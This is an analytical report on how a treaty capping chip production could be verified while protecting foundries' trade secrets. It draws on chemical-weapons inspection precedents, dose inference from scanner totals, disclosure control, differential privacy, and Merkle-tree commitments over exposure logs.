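| Makes other organic chemicals | Under 1,000 tonnes; 1,000 to 10,000; above 10,000 |
| Makes other organic chemicals containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | For each plant: under 200 tonnes; 200 to 1,000; 1,000 to 10,000; above 10,000 |

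Other governments can ask the OPCW for a list of the declared sites, with names, addresses and main activities. In all four cases the list leaves out the production figures, exact or not. This protection is incomplete, because under the convention's confidentiality rules members also routinely receive annual declarations, subject to the annex. Governments also declare exact national totals for each Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemical, with imports and exports for each trading partner. Each shipment between members should therefore appear in two countries' figures, so the OPCW can check one government's figures against another's. The equivalent for scanners would be to compare the foundry's total with the tool maker's.

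Ranges this wide would be useless for enforcing a cap, because a site could raise its output from 1,100 tonnes to 9,900 and stay in the same range. The convention can use them because it doesn't limit how much of a Schedule 3 chemical a country may make. Inspectors visit mainly to check that a site isn't making Schedule 1 chemicals, and the ranges help decide which sites they may visit.

The convention is stricter where the amount itself matters. Inspectors at Schedule 2 plants check production levels against the declarations and have access to records to do so. Each state may run one small plant for Schedule 1 chemicals, limited to one tonne, which the OPCW monitors through inspections and on-site instruments. A cap on wafer passes resembles these cases more than Schedule 3. The best lesson from the chemical precedent is probably to give the inspectorate exact figures and other governments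 much less.

Inspections of sites that report in ranges are also light. The OPCW chooses Schedule 3 sites by weighted random selection, gives at least 120 hours' notice and stays for up to 24 hours unless both sides agree to extend. Inspectors see records only if they and the host government agree that it would help. The OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 2024, ten of them at Schedule 3 sites and 137 at ordinary chemical plants (OPCW, 2025). Each country can receive at most 20 visits a year across those two groups, or three plus 5 per cent of its declared sites if that is lower. The same formula would allow three visits a year to a country with ten declared fabs. That might be enough to check whether a site is making something forbidden, but it is not much for checking monthly totals.

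### How the OPCW protects company secrets

While diplomats were still negotiating the chemical weapons ban, Greco's *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* examined how earlier agreements, including nuclear safeguards and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, handled sensitive data. The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, which came out of those negotiations, requires the organisation to ask for no more information than it needs. Inspectors may not record anything they notice by chance that has no bearing on compliance. Plans and photographs needed only for inspecting one plant may be kept locked up there. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave, and a government gets at least 30 days' notice before an employee is cleared to see confidential information about its territory.

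Governments may classify the information they submit, and the classification determines how carefully the OPCW must handle it (OPCW, *Section M*, 2008). The highest of the three levels is "Highly Protected". In *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission*, Melono (2024) mentions a new label for all unclassified information.

A company has little recourse if these rules fail. The OPCW's director-general can punish staff and, in serious cases, waive their legal immunity, but the confidentiality annex exempts the organisation itself from liability. A commission considers breaches involving the OPCW and a member state, but the annex gives companies no route to it, so a firm whose secrets leaked would depend on its government to act. According to OPCW (2016), nobody had asked the commission to settle a dispute since its creation in 1997. Its members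 still meet every year, and in 2024 they rehearsed conciliation and arbitration on a mock case. The lack of disputes is mildly reassuring, but a company may never discover that a rival learned something from an inspection, or may prefer to keep quiet if it does.

The best-documented breach involved investigative rather than commercial information. OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) concerns two former inspectors and the inquiry into an alleged chemical attack at Douma, Syria, in April 2018. One of them secretly recruited university professors to study two gas cylinders from the scene, gave them a USB drive containing Highly Protected files, and exchanged drafts with them through a personal Gmail account. His assessment appeared on a website in May 2019. After leaving the organisation, the other discussed Highly Protected information with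 staff who had no need to know it. Both had signed secrecy agreements, and both refused to cooperate with the investigation, which found insufficient evidence that either had passed the assessment to the website.

The OPCW responded with compulsory training, yearly staff declarations and a review of its rules. The two inspectors disagreed with the organisation over Douma, and its report mentions no commercial motive, but the case shows how much confidentiality depends on individual inspectors. One of them carried Highly Protected files to outsiders in 2018, and the OPCW opened its investigation only in July 2019, after the assessment had appeared online. A foundry would have less to fear from an inspector who had seen only total wafer counts and exposure hours.

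### Managed access inside a plant

When inspectors enter a chemical plant, the host may use a procedure called managed access to keep some things out of sight. Part X of the verification annex sets out this procedure for challenge inspections, which one member state can demand at short notice at any site in another. The rules for ordinary organic chemical plants also allow it in routine visits. Hosts may remove papers from offices, cover equipment and log off computers. They may also limit sample analysis to checking for the chemicals listed in the schedules. In sensitive areas, they may limit inspectors to a set number or percentage of buildings, which the inspectors choose.

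A host that blocks access must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the hidden object is unrelated to the suspected violation. For example, it might lift part of a cover or let inspectors look into a room from the doorway. Without this requirement, a cheating host could cover whatever it wanted to hide.

Some of these methods would also work in a fab. Inspectors could pick three of ten scanners, or a handful of days, and compare the logs with the declared totals. Following the sample rule, software could read a scanner's log and display only the number of passes. A cover would work less well, because the log holds the pass count and the process settings together. Someone would have to write software that shows the count without the settings, and inspectors would need a reason to trust it.

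Negotiators designed managed access for challenge inspections, where it has little history. An undated Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publication reports that no challenge inspection had taken place anywhere in the world, and OPCW (2025) records no request for one in 2024. The evidence that managed access can protect a determined company from a suspicious foreign government is therefore mostly theoretical.

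### Why the United States rejected the biological protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but has no inspectorate. From 1995, its members negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations and visits, with confidentiality rules much like those of the Chemical Weapons Convention. On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told them that the United States would not accept the draft even with changes. The Arms Control Association, a Washington advocacy group, reported that he would not endorse further negotiations either.

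One of the two main arguments in *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) is that the protocol wouldn't catch violators. The United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, perhaps tens of thousands, and almost any sizeable biological laboratory could be diverted to weapons work. Mahley contrasted this with chemicals, where the dangerous ingredients come from a limited number of recognisable plants and failing to declare one is itself suspicious. The most advanced chip fabs are even fewer and easier to recognise than those plants, so this argument hardly applies to them. It applies somewhat better to older DUV fabs.

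Mahley's other argument concerned military and commercial secrets, and it applies directly to totals. He counted a plant's overall capacity as proprietary because it reveals "market size and profit potential". The arrangement of ordinary production equipment could also reveal efficiencies. Companies would therefore have to use the protocol's safeguards extensively, and they still couldn't be sure what inspectors might infer. Using the safeguards could also make an innocent company look guilty, which a competitor or hostile government could exploit with false accusations. To refute them, the company would have to spend money or reveal secrets, after the commercial damage was done.

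The protocol's defenders thought the commercial risk was exaggerated. Shortly before the rejection, an article published by the Arms Control Association argued that the draft's confidentiality provisions placed no undue burden on the United States and that the text was generous on every point Washington had called critical. At a House hearing on 10 July, where Mahley presented *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2001), the former American diplomat James Leonard accepted that the protocol was imperfect but said completing it would improve American security. Other critics of the American position said several of the objections had no basis in the draft.

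The two sides disagreed mostly about what the visits would achieve. Mahley expected almost no benefit from them, and on that view almost any loss of secrecy was too much. Disclosure is more worthwhile under a cap on chips, because a count of passes is direct evidence of whether a site has kept to the cap. Standard totals would also address part of his worry about false suspicion, since every fab would leave out the same fields and none would have to choose in front of inspectors what to conceal. They would not address his point about capacity. Korean chipmakers raised a similar concern about wafer numbers when they objected to the CHIPS Act forms, and a foundry that shares it would want wide bands, a long delay and as few people as possible to see the exact figure.

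## What outsiders can work out from published totals

A rival who obtained a foundry's totals could still work out some of what its exposure log contains. For example, the rival could estimate a change in dose from total passes and exposure hours. The calculation below is inferred from how scanners work and uses illustrative production figures.

### Estimating dose from two totals

The average time per pass, in seconds, is the exposure hours H divided by the passes W, times 3,600:

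t = 3,600 × H ÷ W

Part of that time is overhead, when the scanner swaps wafers, finds alignment marks and moves from one rectangle to the next. The rest is exposure, which takes longer at a higher dose. So

t = a + k × D

where a is the overhead in seconds, D is the dose, and k is the number of seconds the scanner needs to deliver each millijoule per square centimetre across the wafer. To compare two months, a rival subtracts the overhead from each average and divides, and k cancels out:

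D₂ ÷ D₁ = (t₂ − a) ÷ (t₁ − a)

Suppose one EUV scanner makes 70,000 passes in 490 hours in March, or 25.2 seconds each. In April it makes the same number in 542.5 hours, or 27.9 seconds each. If the overhead per pass is 12 seconds, exposure time has risen from 13.2 seconds to 15.9, so the average dose is about 20 per cent higher. The rival has to guess the overhead, but a rough guess is enough. An overhead of 10 seconds gives a rise of 18 per cent, and 14 seconds gives 24 per cent.

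Published machine speeds can be used to convert the change into an actual dose. *EUV Industrialization*, a set of ASML slides (Maas, Lercel and colleagues, 2023), lists the speed of one EUV model, the NXE:3600D, as 160 wafers an hour at a dose of 30 millijoules per square centimetre, or 22.5 seconds per pass. With the same 12 seconds of overhead, exposure takes 10.5 seconds, so k is 0.35. If the scanner in the example is this model, its average dose rose from about 38 to about 45 millijoules per square centimetre.

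The calculation assumes that dose controls the exposure time, which is only true at higher doses. There, the power of the light source sets the limit, and the stage carrying the wafer has to slow down so that enough light lands on it. Fred Chen explains in *NXE:3400C (EUV) throughput vs. dose*, on a chip-industry forum, that at low doses the scanner is limited by how fast the stage can move. The foundry could then raise the dose a little without slowing down, and the rival would see no change in the totals.

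The calculation also assumes that the light stays equally strong, but the mirror that collects it wears out. Chen reports in *ASML H2 2021 EUV update at SPIE* that the mirror loses 10 per cent of its performance after about 46 days of use, and that operators can slow the stage to keep the dose constant. In the example, a 10 per cent loss of light would lengthen exposure from 13.2 seconds to 14.7 with no change in dose, which accounts for over half of the increase. A more powerful source would shorten exposure and could hide a higher dose.

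A change of product can also raise the average. If 40 per cent of the passes moved to a layer that needs a 50 per cent higher dose, the average would rise by 20 per cent, just as it would if the dose for every layer rose by 20 per cent. The rival could not tell which change had caused the rise. Totals for one machine would reveal more, because a fab may reserve a scanner for a few layers, and the average would then be close to the dose for those layers.

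### Chen's estimate from ASML's fleet totals

ASML periodically reports at conferences how many wafers its EUV machines have exposed worldwide. *Assessing EUV Wafer Output* (Chen, 2023) uses these totals to estimate how heavily the machines were used. Chen fitted a curve through the five available data points to fill in the missing quarters, then divided each quarter's increase in wafers by the average number of machines and by 90 days. The estimate exceeded 1,000 wafers a day per machine in a couple of quarters, then fell to 904 at the end of 2022. That is fewer than 40 wafers an hour, from machines with reported speeds of 120 to 180.

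The curve probably doesn't explain the low figure. ASML's slides give a total of 59 million wafers at the end of 2021, and SemiWiki, a chip-industry website, gave about 70 million a quarter later, when ASML had shipped 136 machines. Applied to these totals without the curve, Chen's method gives roughly 930 wafers a day per machine. Later figures from ASML's slides show the total rising from 111 million to 124 million in the first quarter of 2023, which works out at only about 780 a day per machine.

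Chen considered several explanations, including that the machines might have been idle most of the time or under maintenance. Against maintenance, he cites reports of uptime above 90 per cent. *EUV Wafers Processed and TwinScan Machine Uptime* (Cutress, 2019) gives a lower average of 75 per cent, reported from ASML. Even at that uptime, a machine running at 120 wafers an hour would expose 2,160 a day, so maintenance would not be a sufficient explanation.

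Another explanation was that foundries were using doses above 100 millijoules per square centimetre to prevent random printing defects. The dose formula suggests that this could explain only part of the shortfall. A machine that exposes 904 wafers in 24 hours spends 96 seconds on each. With the speed and overhead used above, a dose of 100 takes 47 seconds per wafer, or about 1,800 wafers a day. To bring the count down to 904 by itself, the dose would have to reach about 240, or somewhat less on older, slower machines.

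ASML's totals appear to count EUV passes rather than wafers, a question Chen also raised. If ASML counted each wafer once, however many EUV layers it receives, a machine running 120 passes an hour at 15 layers per wafer would finish only 8 wafers an hour, well below the observed 40. The totals also grew by about 52 million in 2022, while TSMC's reported output was at most 150,000 wafers a month, or 1.8 million a year.

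Finally, he allowed for research and development wafers by trying three ways of dividing the machines' time between production, research and idleness. These gave monthly production of about 250,000, 420,000 and 930,000 wafers, with the machines idle at least 60 per cent of the time in each case. The arithmetic is loose, since 930,000 wafers with 15 EUV layers each would need 14 million passes a month, about three times what the whole fleet made.

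He concluded that the machines were either idle more than 60 per cent of the time or running at under 40 wafers an hour, as very high doses would cause. He could not tell which from his totals, because a machine that is often idle and a slow one can produce the same daily count. Exposure hours would have helped, since 904 wafers take seven and a half hours at 120 wafers an hour, while slow passes would have kept the machines exposing for most of the day.

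ASML's slides also show that 51 machines each exposed more than 500,000 wafers in 2022, or at least 1,370 a day. These machines accounted for almost half of the year's exposures, and the other hundred or so averaged little more than 700 wafers a day. This suggests that idle, research or newly delivered machines lower the overall average more than high doses everywhere do. ASML's chart counts machines from the date of shipment, but installing one takes months.

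A treaty verifier would want both passes and hours to tell slow machines from idle ones, but a rival needs the same two figures to estimate dose.

### Subtracting one total from another

ASML has also begun to publish totals for its newest scanners, called High-NA EUV. Numerical aperture (NA) measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather, and raising it from 0.33 to 0.55 lets these machines print finer lines. Malik, in *The Future Of EUV*, dates the 500,000th High-NA wafer to December 2025. TrendForce's *ASML Advances High-NA EUV Toward HVM as 10 Systems Reportedly Go Live* (2026) gave a total of more than 1.35 million wafers on 1 September, from ten machines at four customers.

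The difference between the two totals shows that customers exposed about 850,000 wafers in some eight months. If all ten machines ran throughout, each averaged roughly 340 wafers a day, compared with the 3,240 a day possible at the latest model's acceptance-test speed of 135 an hour. Breakdowns can't explain the gap, since 聯合新聞網's *ASML High NA EUV 走向量產 已有4家客戶完成裝機* reports that the machines are available 84 per cent of the time. Customers may have been using them mainly for research, or some of the ten may have started late.

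The dates matter as much as the totals. Tom's Hardware's *Intel surpasses one million High-NA EUV wafers processed* says that ASML announced a total of over 500,000 wafers in April 2026. If the total was actually near 500,000 then, the recent pace would be well over 50% faster.

ASML and Intel jointly announced on 8 September that Intel alone had processed more than a million High-NA wafers, including tests, research and production (ASML, 2026). Amir (2026), in *Intel says it has already passed a million High-NA EUV wafers*, put Intel's share of all High-NA wafers at about three-quarters, so the other three customers had processed about 350,000 between them. That number is rough because both totals are "more than" figures and were published a week apart. Intel has at least three of the ten machines. If it has exactly three, the other seven have averaged around 50,000 wafers each.

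An analyst could conclude that the other customers were still experimenting, which is consistent with their public plans. According to The Business Times' *ASML extends chipmaking dominance as customers embrace High NA*, Samsung and SK Hynix intend to use High-NA in production from 2028 and TSMC from 2030. Here subtraction mostly confirmed what the companies had already announced, but it would work just as well on a company that had announced nothing.

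Each customer can learn more than the public because it knows its own count. If one of the three had exposed 150,000 wafers, it would know that the other two had exposed about 200,000 together. Two of them could pool their counts to find the third's. In a group of two, each could subtract its own count from the total to find the other's.

Successive totals can also reveal when production rises sharply. According to Cutress, chipmakers exposed about 900,000 wafers with EUV in 2018 and 2.5 million in 2019, when chips such as Huawei's Kirin 990 5G were coming out. Treaty reports would reveal such increases every month. If a national total began to include a new fab while the other fabs' output stayed steady, the increase would equal the new fab's output.

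Publishing a running twelve-month sum instead of monthly figures would protect less than it seems. Each time, the office adds the newest month and drops the one from a year earlier, so

R(this month) − R(last month) = w(this month) − w(same month last year)

where R is the running sum and w is a month's passes. A rival who had learned the monthly figures for any one year could recover every later month. Totals from different sources combine in the same way. If ASML kept publishing worldwide EUV passes and the treaty published those of its members, anyone could subtract to estimate production in the countries outside the treaty.

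### Rules that statistics offices use

Statistics offices face the same problem when they publish sales or wages for an industry with few firms. Their methods are called statistical disclosure control and are covered in the *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2025). The simplest rule sets a minimum group size. *Statistical disclosure control in tabular data* gives the example of a salary table in which a cell covers only two people, so each can work out the other's pay. An office might therefore publish a total only if at least three firms contribute to it.

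A minimum number of contributors doesn't protect a total that one firm dominates. A dominance rule bars publication of any total in which the n largest contributors supply more than k per cent. *Producing Safe Tables* describes n = 3 and k = 70 as a common choice. With those values, ASML's High-NA total would fail because Intel alone has about 74 per cent. Any total from four customers would also fail, since the three largest always supply at least 75 per cent. A total from five equal contributors would pass, with the three largest supplying 60 per cent, but chipmakers aren't equal in size. TSMC's share would probably rule out publishing a total for Taiwan.

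Under the p-per-cent rule, the office may not publish a total if the second-largest firm could subtract its own figure from it and estimate the largest firm's figure to within p per cent. Suppose three foundries make 500,000, 80,000 and 20,000 passes. The second subtracts its 80,000 from the total of 600,000 and gets 520,000, which is only 4 per cent too high. If p is 10, the office may not publish the total.

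If an office withheld one fab's passes but published the national total and every other fab's figure, readers could find the missing number by subtraction. Withholding one figure therefore often requires withholding another, which statisticians call secondary suppression. *CSO Best Practice for Statistical Disclosure Control of Tabular Data*, by Linehan and Dineen, covers this for Ireland's statistics office, along with the problem of linked tables.

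Withholding either passes or hours from governments would prevent them from calculating dose. The inspectorate needs the hours to check for omitted passes, so it could receive both figures while other governments received only passes. This protection would weaken if outsiders could estimate the hours, for example from the fab's electricity use.

None of these rules can protect the figure for a single site, which is a group of one. They are useful for deciding what an inspectorate may pass on.

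### Adding random noise

Differential privacy is a guarantee that published results will look almost the same whether or not the data contain a particular item. Computer scientists devised it in 2006, and it usually involves adding random noise to a total before publishing it. A procedure M satisfies it at level ε if, for any two datasets A and B that differ only in the protected item, and any set S of possible results,

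P(M(A) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(B) is in S)

The smaller ε is, the less anyone can learn from the result about which dataset is the real one. For a total, a standard method is to draw the noise from the Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. Its scale is

b = Δ ÷ ε

where Δ is the most that the protected item can change the total. The noise exceeds three times b in either direction only about one time in twenty.

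The amount of noise needed depends on what it has to protect. A census protects individual people, so a count of residents needs very little noise. Protecting a single exposure pass would also require little noise, but it would not help a foundry, which wants to hide something like the launch of a new product. Suppose, for illustration, that a site makes 600,000 EUV passes a month and that a launch adds 3,000 wafers at 20 passes each, or 60,000 passes. Hiding the launch with ε = 1 requires noise with a scale of 60,000 passes, so the published figure would be wrong by more than 180,000 one month in twenty.

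Suppose that 600,000 is also the monthly cap, and that the verifier sees only the noisy figure. If it accepts a false alarm in 5 per cent of months when the site is exactly at the cap, it can raise an alarm only when the published figure exceeds the cap by at least 138,000. Its chances of catching a violation in a single month are as follows.

| Passes above the cap | Extra wafers | Chance of an alarm |
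|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5% |
| 60,000 | 3,000 | 14% |
| 120,000 | 6,000 | 37% |
| 180,000 | 9,000 | 75% |

A violation the size of the launch would go undetected about six times in seven. A better test would not improve this, because the privacy definition limits the chance of an alarm to 13.6 per cent, which is e times the false-alarm rate. The published total does not show which product the wafers are for, so noise that hides 3,000 legal wafers also hides 3,000 illegal ones.

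If the site draws fresh noise and exceeds the cap by 60,000 passes every month, the excess adds up faster than the noise, so the verifier becomes more likely to detect it. A test on the combined figures would detect the excess about half the time after six months and about four times in five after twelve. By then the site would have made 36,000 extra wafers, more than a month's normal output. A rival could detect the launch over the same period, but the product might already be on sale. Reusing the same noise every month would be worse for the foundry, because a rival could cancel it out by subtracting one month's total from the next.

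Someone also has to draw the noise honestly. If the foundry did it alone, it could keep drawing until it got a low number.

Noise is more practical for large groups of sites. Across ten such sites, the same noise would be about 1 per cent of a total of 6 million passes, small enough for other governments to follow national trends. But it would still hide the same 3,000 wafers a month, so the inspectorate should add noise only to the figures it publishes or passes on.

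### Whether better analysis helps the verifier or the rival

In *Proving the Negative* (War on the Rocks, 2026), Mark Daley argues that better AI analysis will make it easier both to detect violations and to infer what states want to keep secret. His example is a US–China agreement on declaring large AI training runs. He suggests that even a narrow series of totals could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially if a foreign government combined it with satellite images and data on power use and hiring. Future systems could also extract more from stored data. A state that fears this will restrict what it shares, which leaves the other side less certain and more likely to ask for access. More capable monitoring could therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

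Chen's estimate suggests a limit to the first part of this argument. A more powerful system given the same five totals could not have told slow machines from idle ones either, because the totals don't contain that information. The count of 51 busy machines narrowed the possibilities because it was new evidence. The danger comes from combining sources, which AI could make much easier.

Combining a scanner's published totals with its electricity record would help both the analyst and the verifier. The analyst could estimate the scanner's overhead and the wear on its mirror, which would remove much of the uncertainty in the dose calculation. The verifier could tell from the same record whether the foundry had left out hours. Daley is right about this case. Differential privacy would limit how much a noisy total could add to what either side knows, however good their software, but it would not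 stop them from learning the same thing elsewhere.

Stored data matters less to a foundry than to a government hiding the size of its chip stockpile. A foundry's settings lose value with age, but chips made in 2026 might still be running in 2031.

Analysis also can't determine how much uncertainty is acceptable. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a proposed nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven, and that both numbers were political judgements. Negotiators choosing ε would make a similar judgement about how many undetected wafers to tolerate.

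Exposure hours could easily set off the cycle that Daley describes. A foundry might withhold them for fear of revealing its dose. Without them, the verifier could no longer check for omitted passes and might ask for figures from each machine, which would reveal stoppages and possibly the doses for individual layers.

Daley proposes separating the evidence of compliance from all other information, both technically and in how institutions handle it. He admits that nobody has shown this would work for AI computing against a hostile state. The separation may be easier for scanners, because a verifier doesn't need the dose to know whether a site kept to its limit on passes. For example, the verifier could learn only whether the average time per pass was between 15 and 35 seconds. A rival who saw that answer would learn almost nothing about dose. The test would catch a foundry that left out a third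 of its passes, but not one that left out a tenth.

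## Committing to exposure logs without handing them over

Even a test as narrow as the average time per pass relies on a log that the foundry holds and could rewrite before anyone looks at it. With a cryptographic commitment, the foundry computes a short string from each day's log, sends the string to the verifier and keeps the log. If it later changes an entry, the log no longer matches the string. The method comes from general cryptography, and researchers have designed versions for nuclear arms control. Its application to scanners below is inference, and the production figures are illustrative.

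### How a hash fixes a record

The string usually comes from a hash function, a calculation that turns data of any length into an output of fixed length, such as 256 bits. Anyone who has the data can quickly calculate the output. It is infeasible to find two different inputs with the same output, or to recover the data from the output if the data are hard to guess.

A commitment must be hiding, so that someone who holds only the commitment can't work out the record, and binding, so that whoever made it can't later produce a different record that matches it. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry, 2025) defines both properties for a system that tracks warheads.

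A bare hash is binding, but it doesn't hide anything easy to guess. Suppose a foundry publishes the hash of its monthly wafer count. If the count is below 100,000, a rival can hash every number from 0 to 99,999 and look for the match, which takes a laptop less than a second. A dose would be easier still, since there are only about 6,000 values between 20 and 80 millijoules per square centimetre in steps of a hundredth. The foundry therefore draws a long random number r and hashes it together with the record m:

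C = H(r ‖ m)

where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two strings end to end. To open the commitment, the foundry reveals m and r, and the verifier recalculates C. If r has 256 random binary digits, the rival would have to try about 2^256 values of it for each possible count, which no computer could ever do.

Every record needs its own random number. If two layers had the same dose and shared a random number, their hashes would be identical, and a rival would learn that the doses matched. Perry's design avoids storing a separate number for every field of 2.2 million monthly log entries by deriving each one from a single secret key and the field's position. The foundry would have to guard that key closely, because a thief could again guess counts and doses and check them against the hashes.

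Hash functions also become less secure over time. Breaking the binding property of a 256-bit hash by brute force takes about 2^128 attempts, far fewer than the 2^256 needed to recover a hidden input, because a cheat may choose both colliding records. Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2018), in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, note that older functions have usually failed through collisions. After many years of warnings about SHA-1, a once-standard function, researchers produced two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash.

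Governments may also distrust each other's hash standards. Perry's system therefore calculates both an American hash and a Russian one and writes them side by side. An American–Chinese treaty could do the same with America's SHA-256 and China's SM3. The commitment stays binding as long as either function is sound, but a flaw that exposed the input of one function would expose the record even if the other were secure. A badly chosen pair is therefore a greater risk to the foundry than to the verifier. Philippe and colleagues point to more elaborate combinations that preserve each property, binding or secrecy, if at least one of the functions has it.

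### Opening one lot out of thousands

If the foundry hashed a whole day's log at once, it could only open all of it or none. A Merkle tree solves this by hashing the records separately and then hashing the hashes together in pairs. With four lots, the foundry first calculates a hash for each, called a leaf:

h₁ = H(r₁ ‖ lot 1), and likewise h₂, h₃ and h₄

It then combines them:

A = H(h₁ ‖ h₂)
B = H(h₃ ‖ h₄)
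root = H(A ‖ B)

The foundry sends the verifier only the root. To open lot 3, it reveals r₃, h₄, A and the lot's record. The verifier calculates h₃ from the record and r₃, then B from h₃ and h₄, then the root from A and B, and compares the result with the root it received earlier. The verifier learns nothing about the other three lots, because it sees only hashes made from them.

The number of extra hashes grows slowly as the number of records rises. A site that makes 2.2 million passes a month handles about 2,900 lot visits to scanners a day. In a tree with room for 4,096 visits, opening one requires 12 extra hashes, which take up less than 400 bytes. In Perry's prototype, committing to one record took 157 milliseconds on an ordinary cloud computer, so committing to a day's 2,900 records would take less than eight minutes.

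Perry also builds a small tree inside each record, with a leaf for every field. For a scanner log, this would let the foundry open the time of an exposure while keeping its dose sealed. The one remaining leak is that the number of extra hashes shows the size of the tree to within a factor of two. The foundry can hide it by adding dummy leaves until every day's tree is the same size.

### Dating a commitment

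A verifier also needs to know when the foundry made a commitment. The verifier's own record of receipt gives the latest possible time. To establish the earliest, Philippe and colleagues put a random number from an outside party into every record before hashing it. If the verifier releases a fresh number each morning and the foundry includes it, the foundry can't have calculated the commitment before that morning, so it can't reuse last month's commitment or submit a batch prepared before the treaty began.

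The random number shows that the hash was calculated after the number was released, but not when the logged events happened. A foundry could write a month of false entries in advance and add each morning's number to that day's entries just before hashing them. The deadline for receiving the hash probably matters more, because a foundry that commits once a month has weeks to make a false log agree with its electricity bills and the tool maker's service visits, while one that commits every evening has a few hours.

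In Perry's system, each update to a warhead's record also contains the root of the previous update. Anyone who altered an old record would break every later link. A foundry could do the same by including the previous day's root in each day's tree.

### A sealed declaration for North Korea

Philippe and colleagues designed their scheme for the 2018 talks between the United States and North Korea. The United States wanted a complete declaration of nuclear sites and weapons at the start. For North Korea, that declaration would also be a list of targets if the talks collapsed. Under the proposal, North Korean diplomats could bring a piece of paper with 256 or 512 binary digits, the root of a tree that covers the whole declaration.

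The tree has one leaf for each point on a map grid that runs from 37.5 to 43.5 degrees north and from 124 to 131 degrees east, in steps of one minute of latitude and longitude (roughly a mile). That gives 420 × 360 = 151,200 points. Writing a point's two coordinates in binary and joining them produces an 18-digit key, whose digits give the path from the root to that point's leaf. Each leaf holds a commitment either to the details of a site or to the absence of one. North Korea probably has 100 to 200 relevant sites, so nearly all the leaves would be empty, but nobody could tell which ones without the random numbers used in the commitments.

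The outer message in each site's record contains a random number from North Korea, another from the inspectors, the site's type, coordinates and status, and the hash of an inner message. The inner message lists the warheads, missiles, uranium and plutonium at the site. North Korea could therefore reveal that a storage site exists months before revealing what the site holds.

North Korea would then freeze production, commit to the inventory at each site and agree not to move anything between sites. Satellites could monitor for such movement. North Korea would open one site at a time and invite American inspectors to compare the contents with the record and tag what they found. Each successful visit would make the unopened part of the declaration more credible, and each side could match the pace to the other's concessions.

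Those visits test whether the opened entries are correct. To test whether the list is complete, the United States could name the coordinates of a place it suspected, and North Korea would have to open that leaf. If the leaf contained a site, the two sides would schedule a later visit. If it was empty, inspectors would go there to check for forbidden activity. Philippe and colleagues argue that the risk of such a visit gives North Korea a reason to declare everything from the start.

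The argument depends on American intelligence, since nobody would ask about a hidden site without first suspecting it existed. Each question would also show North Korea what American satellites or agents had noticed, and a truthful answer would confirm a target before any visit. Confirming a target is less of a concern for a fab, whose location is public.

### A leaf for every scanner and time slot

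A scanner log can be laid out as a grid, with scanners on one axis and time on the other. At 24 seconds per pass, an EUV scanner prints a lot of 25 wafers in ten minutes, so the grid uses ten-minute slots. The illustrative site has 34 scanners, which gives 34 × 144 = 4,896 cells per day and about 147,000 per month, nearly as many as the North Korean map has points. Six bits can identify the scanner, and eight can identify the slot of the day. A pass belongs to the slot in which it starts.

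If a tree has one leaf per lot, the foundry can omit lots, and the verifier has no leaf to request for a missing one. If it instead has one leaf for each scanner in each time slot, the foundry must commit to a value for every slot, and an empty leaf is a claim that the scanner was idle. If a power meter shows that scanner 7 was exposing wafers at 3:10 a.m. on a Tuesday, the verifier can request that leaf, and an empty one means the foundry made a false declaration. The tree is also the same size whatever the site produces, so its size does not reveal output.

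The layers need more care than in the North Korean scheme, because even a count can give away a setting. If a scanner worked without pause, 25 passes in a slot mean 24 seconds each, and 20 passes mean 30 seconds. With the overhead and machine speed used earlier to estimate dose, those times correspond to about 34 and 51 millijoules per square centimetre. A possible arrangement is:

| Layer | Contents | When the foundry would open it |
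|---|---|---|
| Outer | Whether the scanner exposed anything in the slot | In routine random checks |
| Next | Number of passes | If the outer layer conflicts with other evidence |
| Next | Lot and reticle identifiers | In a formal dispute about that slot |
| Innermost | Dose, focus and alignment corrections | Only as a last resort, if at all |

The routine check then shows only whether the machine was busy. The verifier still wants the month's total, and ordinary hashes can't be added up, so the total requires commitments that can be added together without opening them. The grid also can't reveal a scanner that is missing from the register, since that machine has no leaves.

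### How many entries to open

If a fraction f of the entries is false, a randomly chosen one is honest with probability 1 − f. All n of a random sample are honest with probability (1 − f)^n, so the chance of drawing at least one false entry is

1 − (1 − f)^n

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses this formula for checking computing jobs. It gives the following chances:

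| Entries opened | If 1% are false | If 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | Above 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Nearly 100% | 95% |

Opening 300 entries works about as well for a log of two million entries as for one of 20,000. At the illustrative site, 1 per cent of EUV passes is 6,000 a month, enough for 300 wafers. Catching a foundry that hides only 30 wafers a month takes ten times as many openings, or about 3,000.

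The formula holds only if the verifier can recognise a false entry when it opens one. A false entry that the foundry committed to will still match the root, so the verifier needs other evidence to compare it with, such as a meter reading or the tool maker's records. If that evidence exposes only half of the false entries, 300 openings give a 78 per cent chance of detecting a 1 per cent violation, and getting back to 95 per cent takes about 600.

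With such evidence, a verifier can use the slot tree to catch the foundry that cuts both its reported passes and its hours by a tenth. To hide the 400 missing hours, the foundry has to falsely declare 2,400 slots empty, or 5.6 per cent of the 43,200 slots for its ten EUV scanners in a month. A verifier who checks 53 random slots has a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one of them. A verifier with the full meter record could add up the busy hours instead, but would also see every stoppage. If the meter's record is sealed in its own tree, the verifier needs to see only the 53 slots.

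### Who chooses the sample and what it gives away

The arithmetic works only if the opened entries are chosen at random. A foundry that chose them itself would open honest ones. Philippe and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea may prefer to choose the order itself, starting with sites that are already known or less sensitive, though random selection would build more confidence. If the verifier chose, it could open only entries for the layers of the foundry's newest process.

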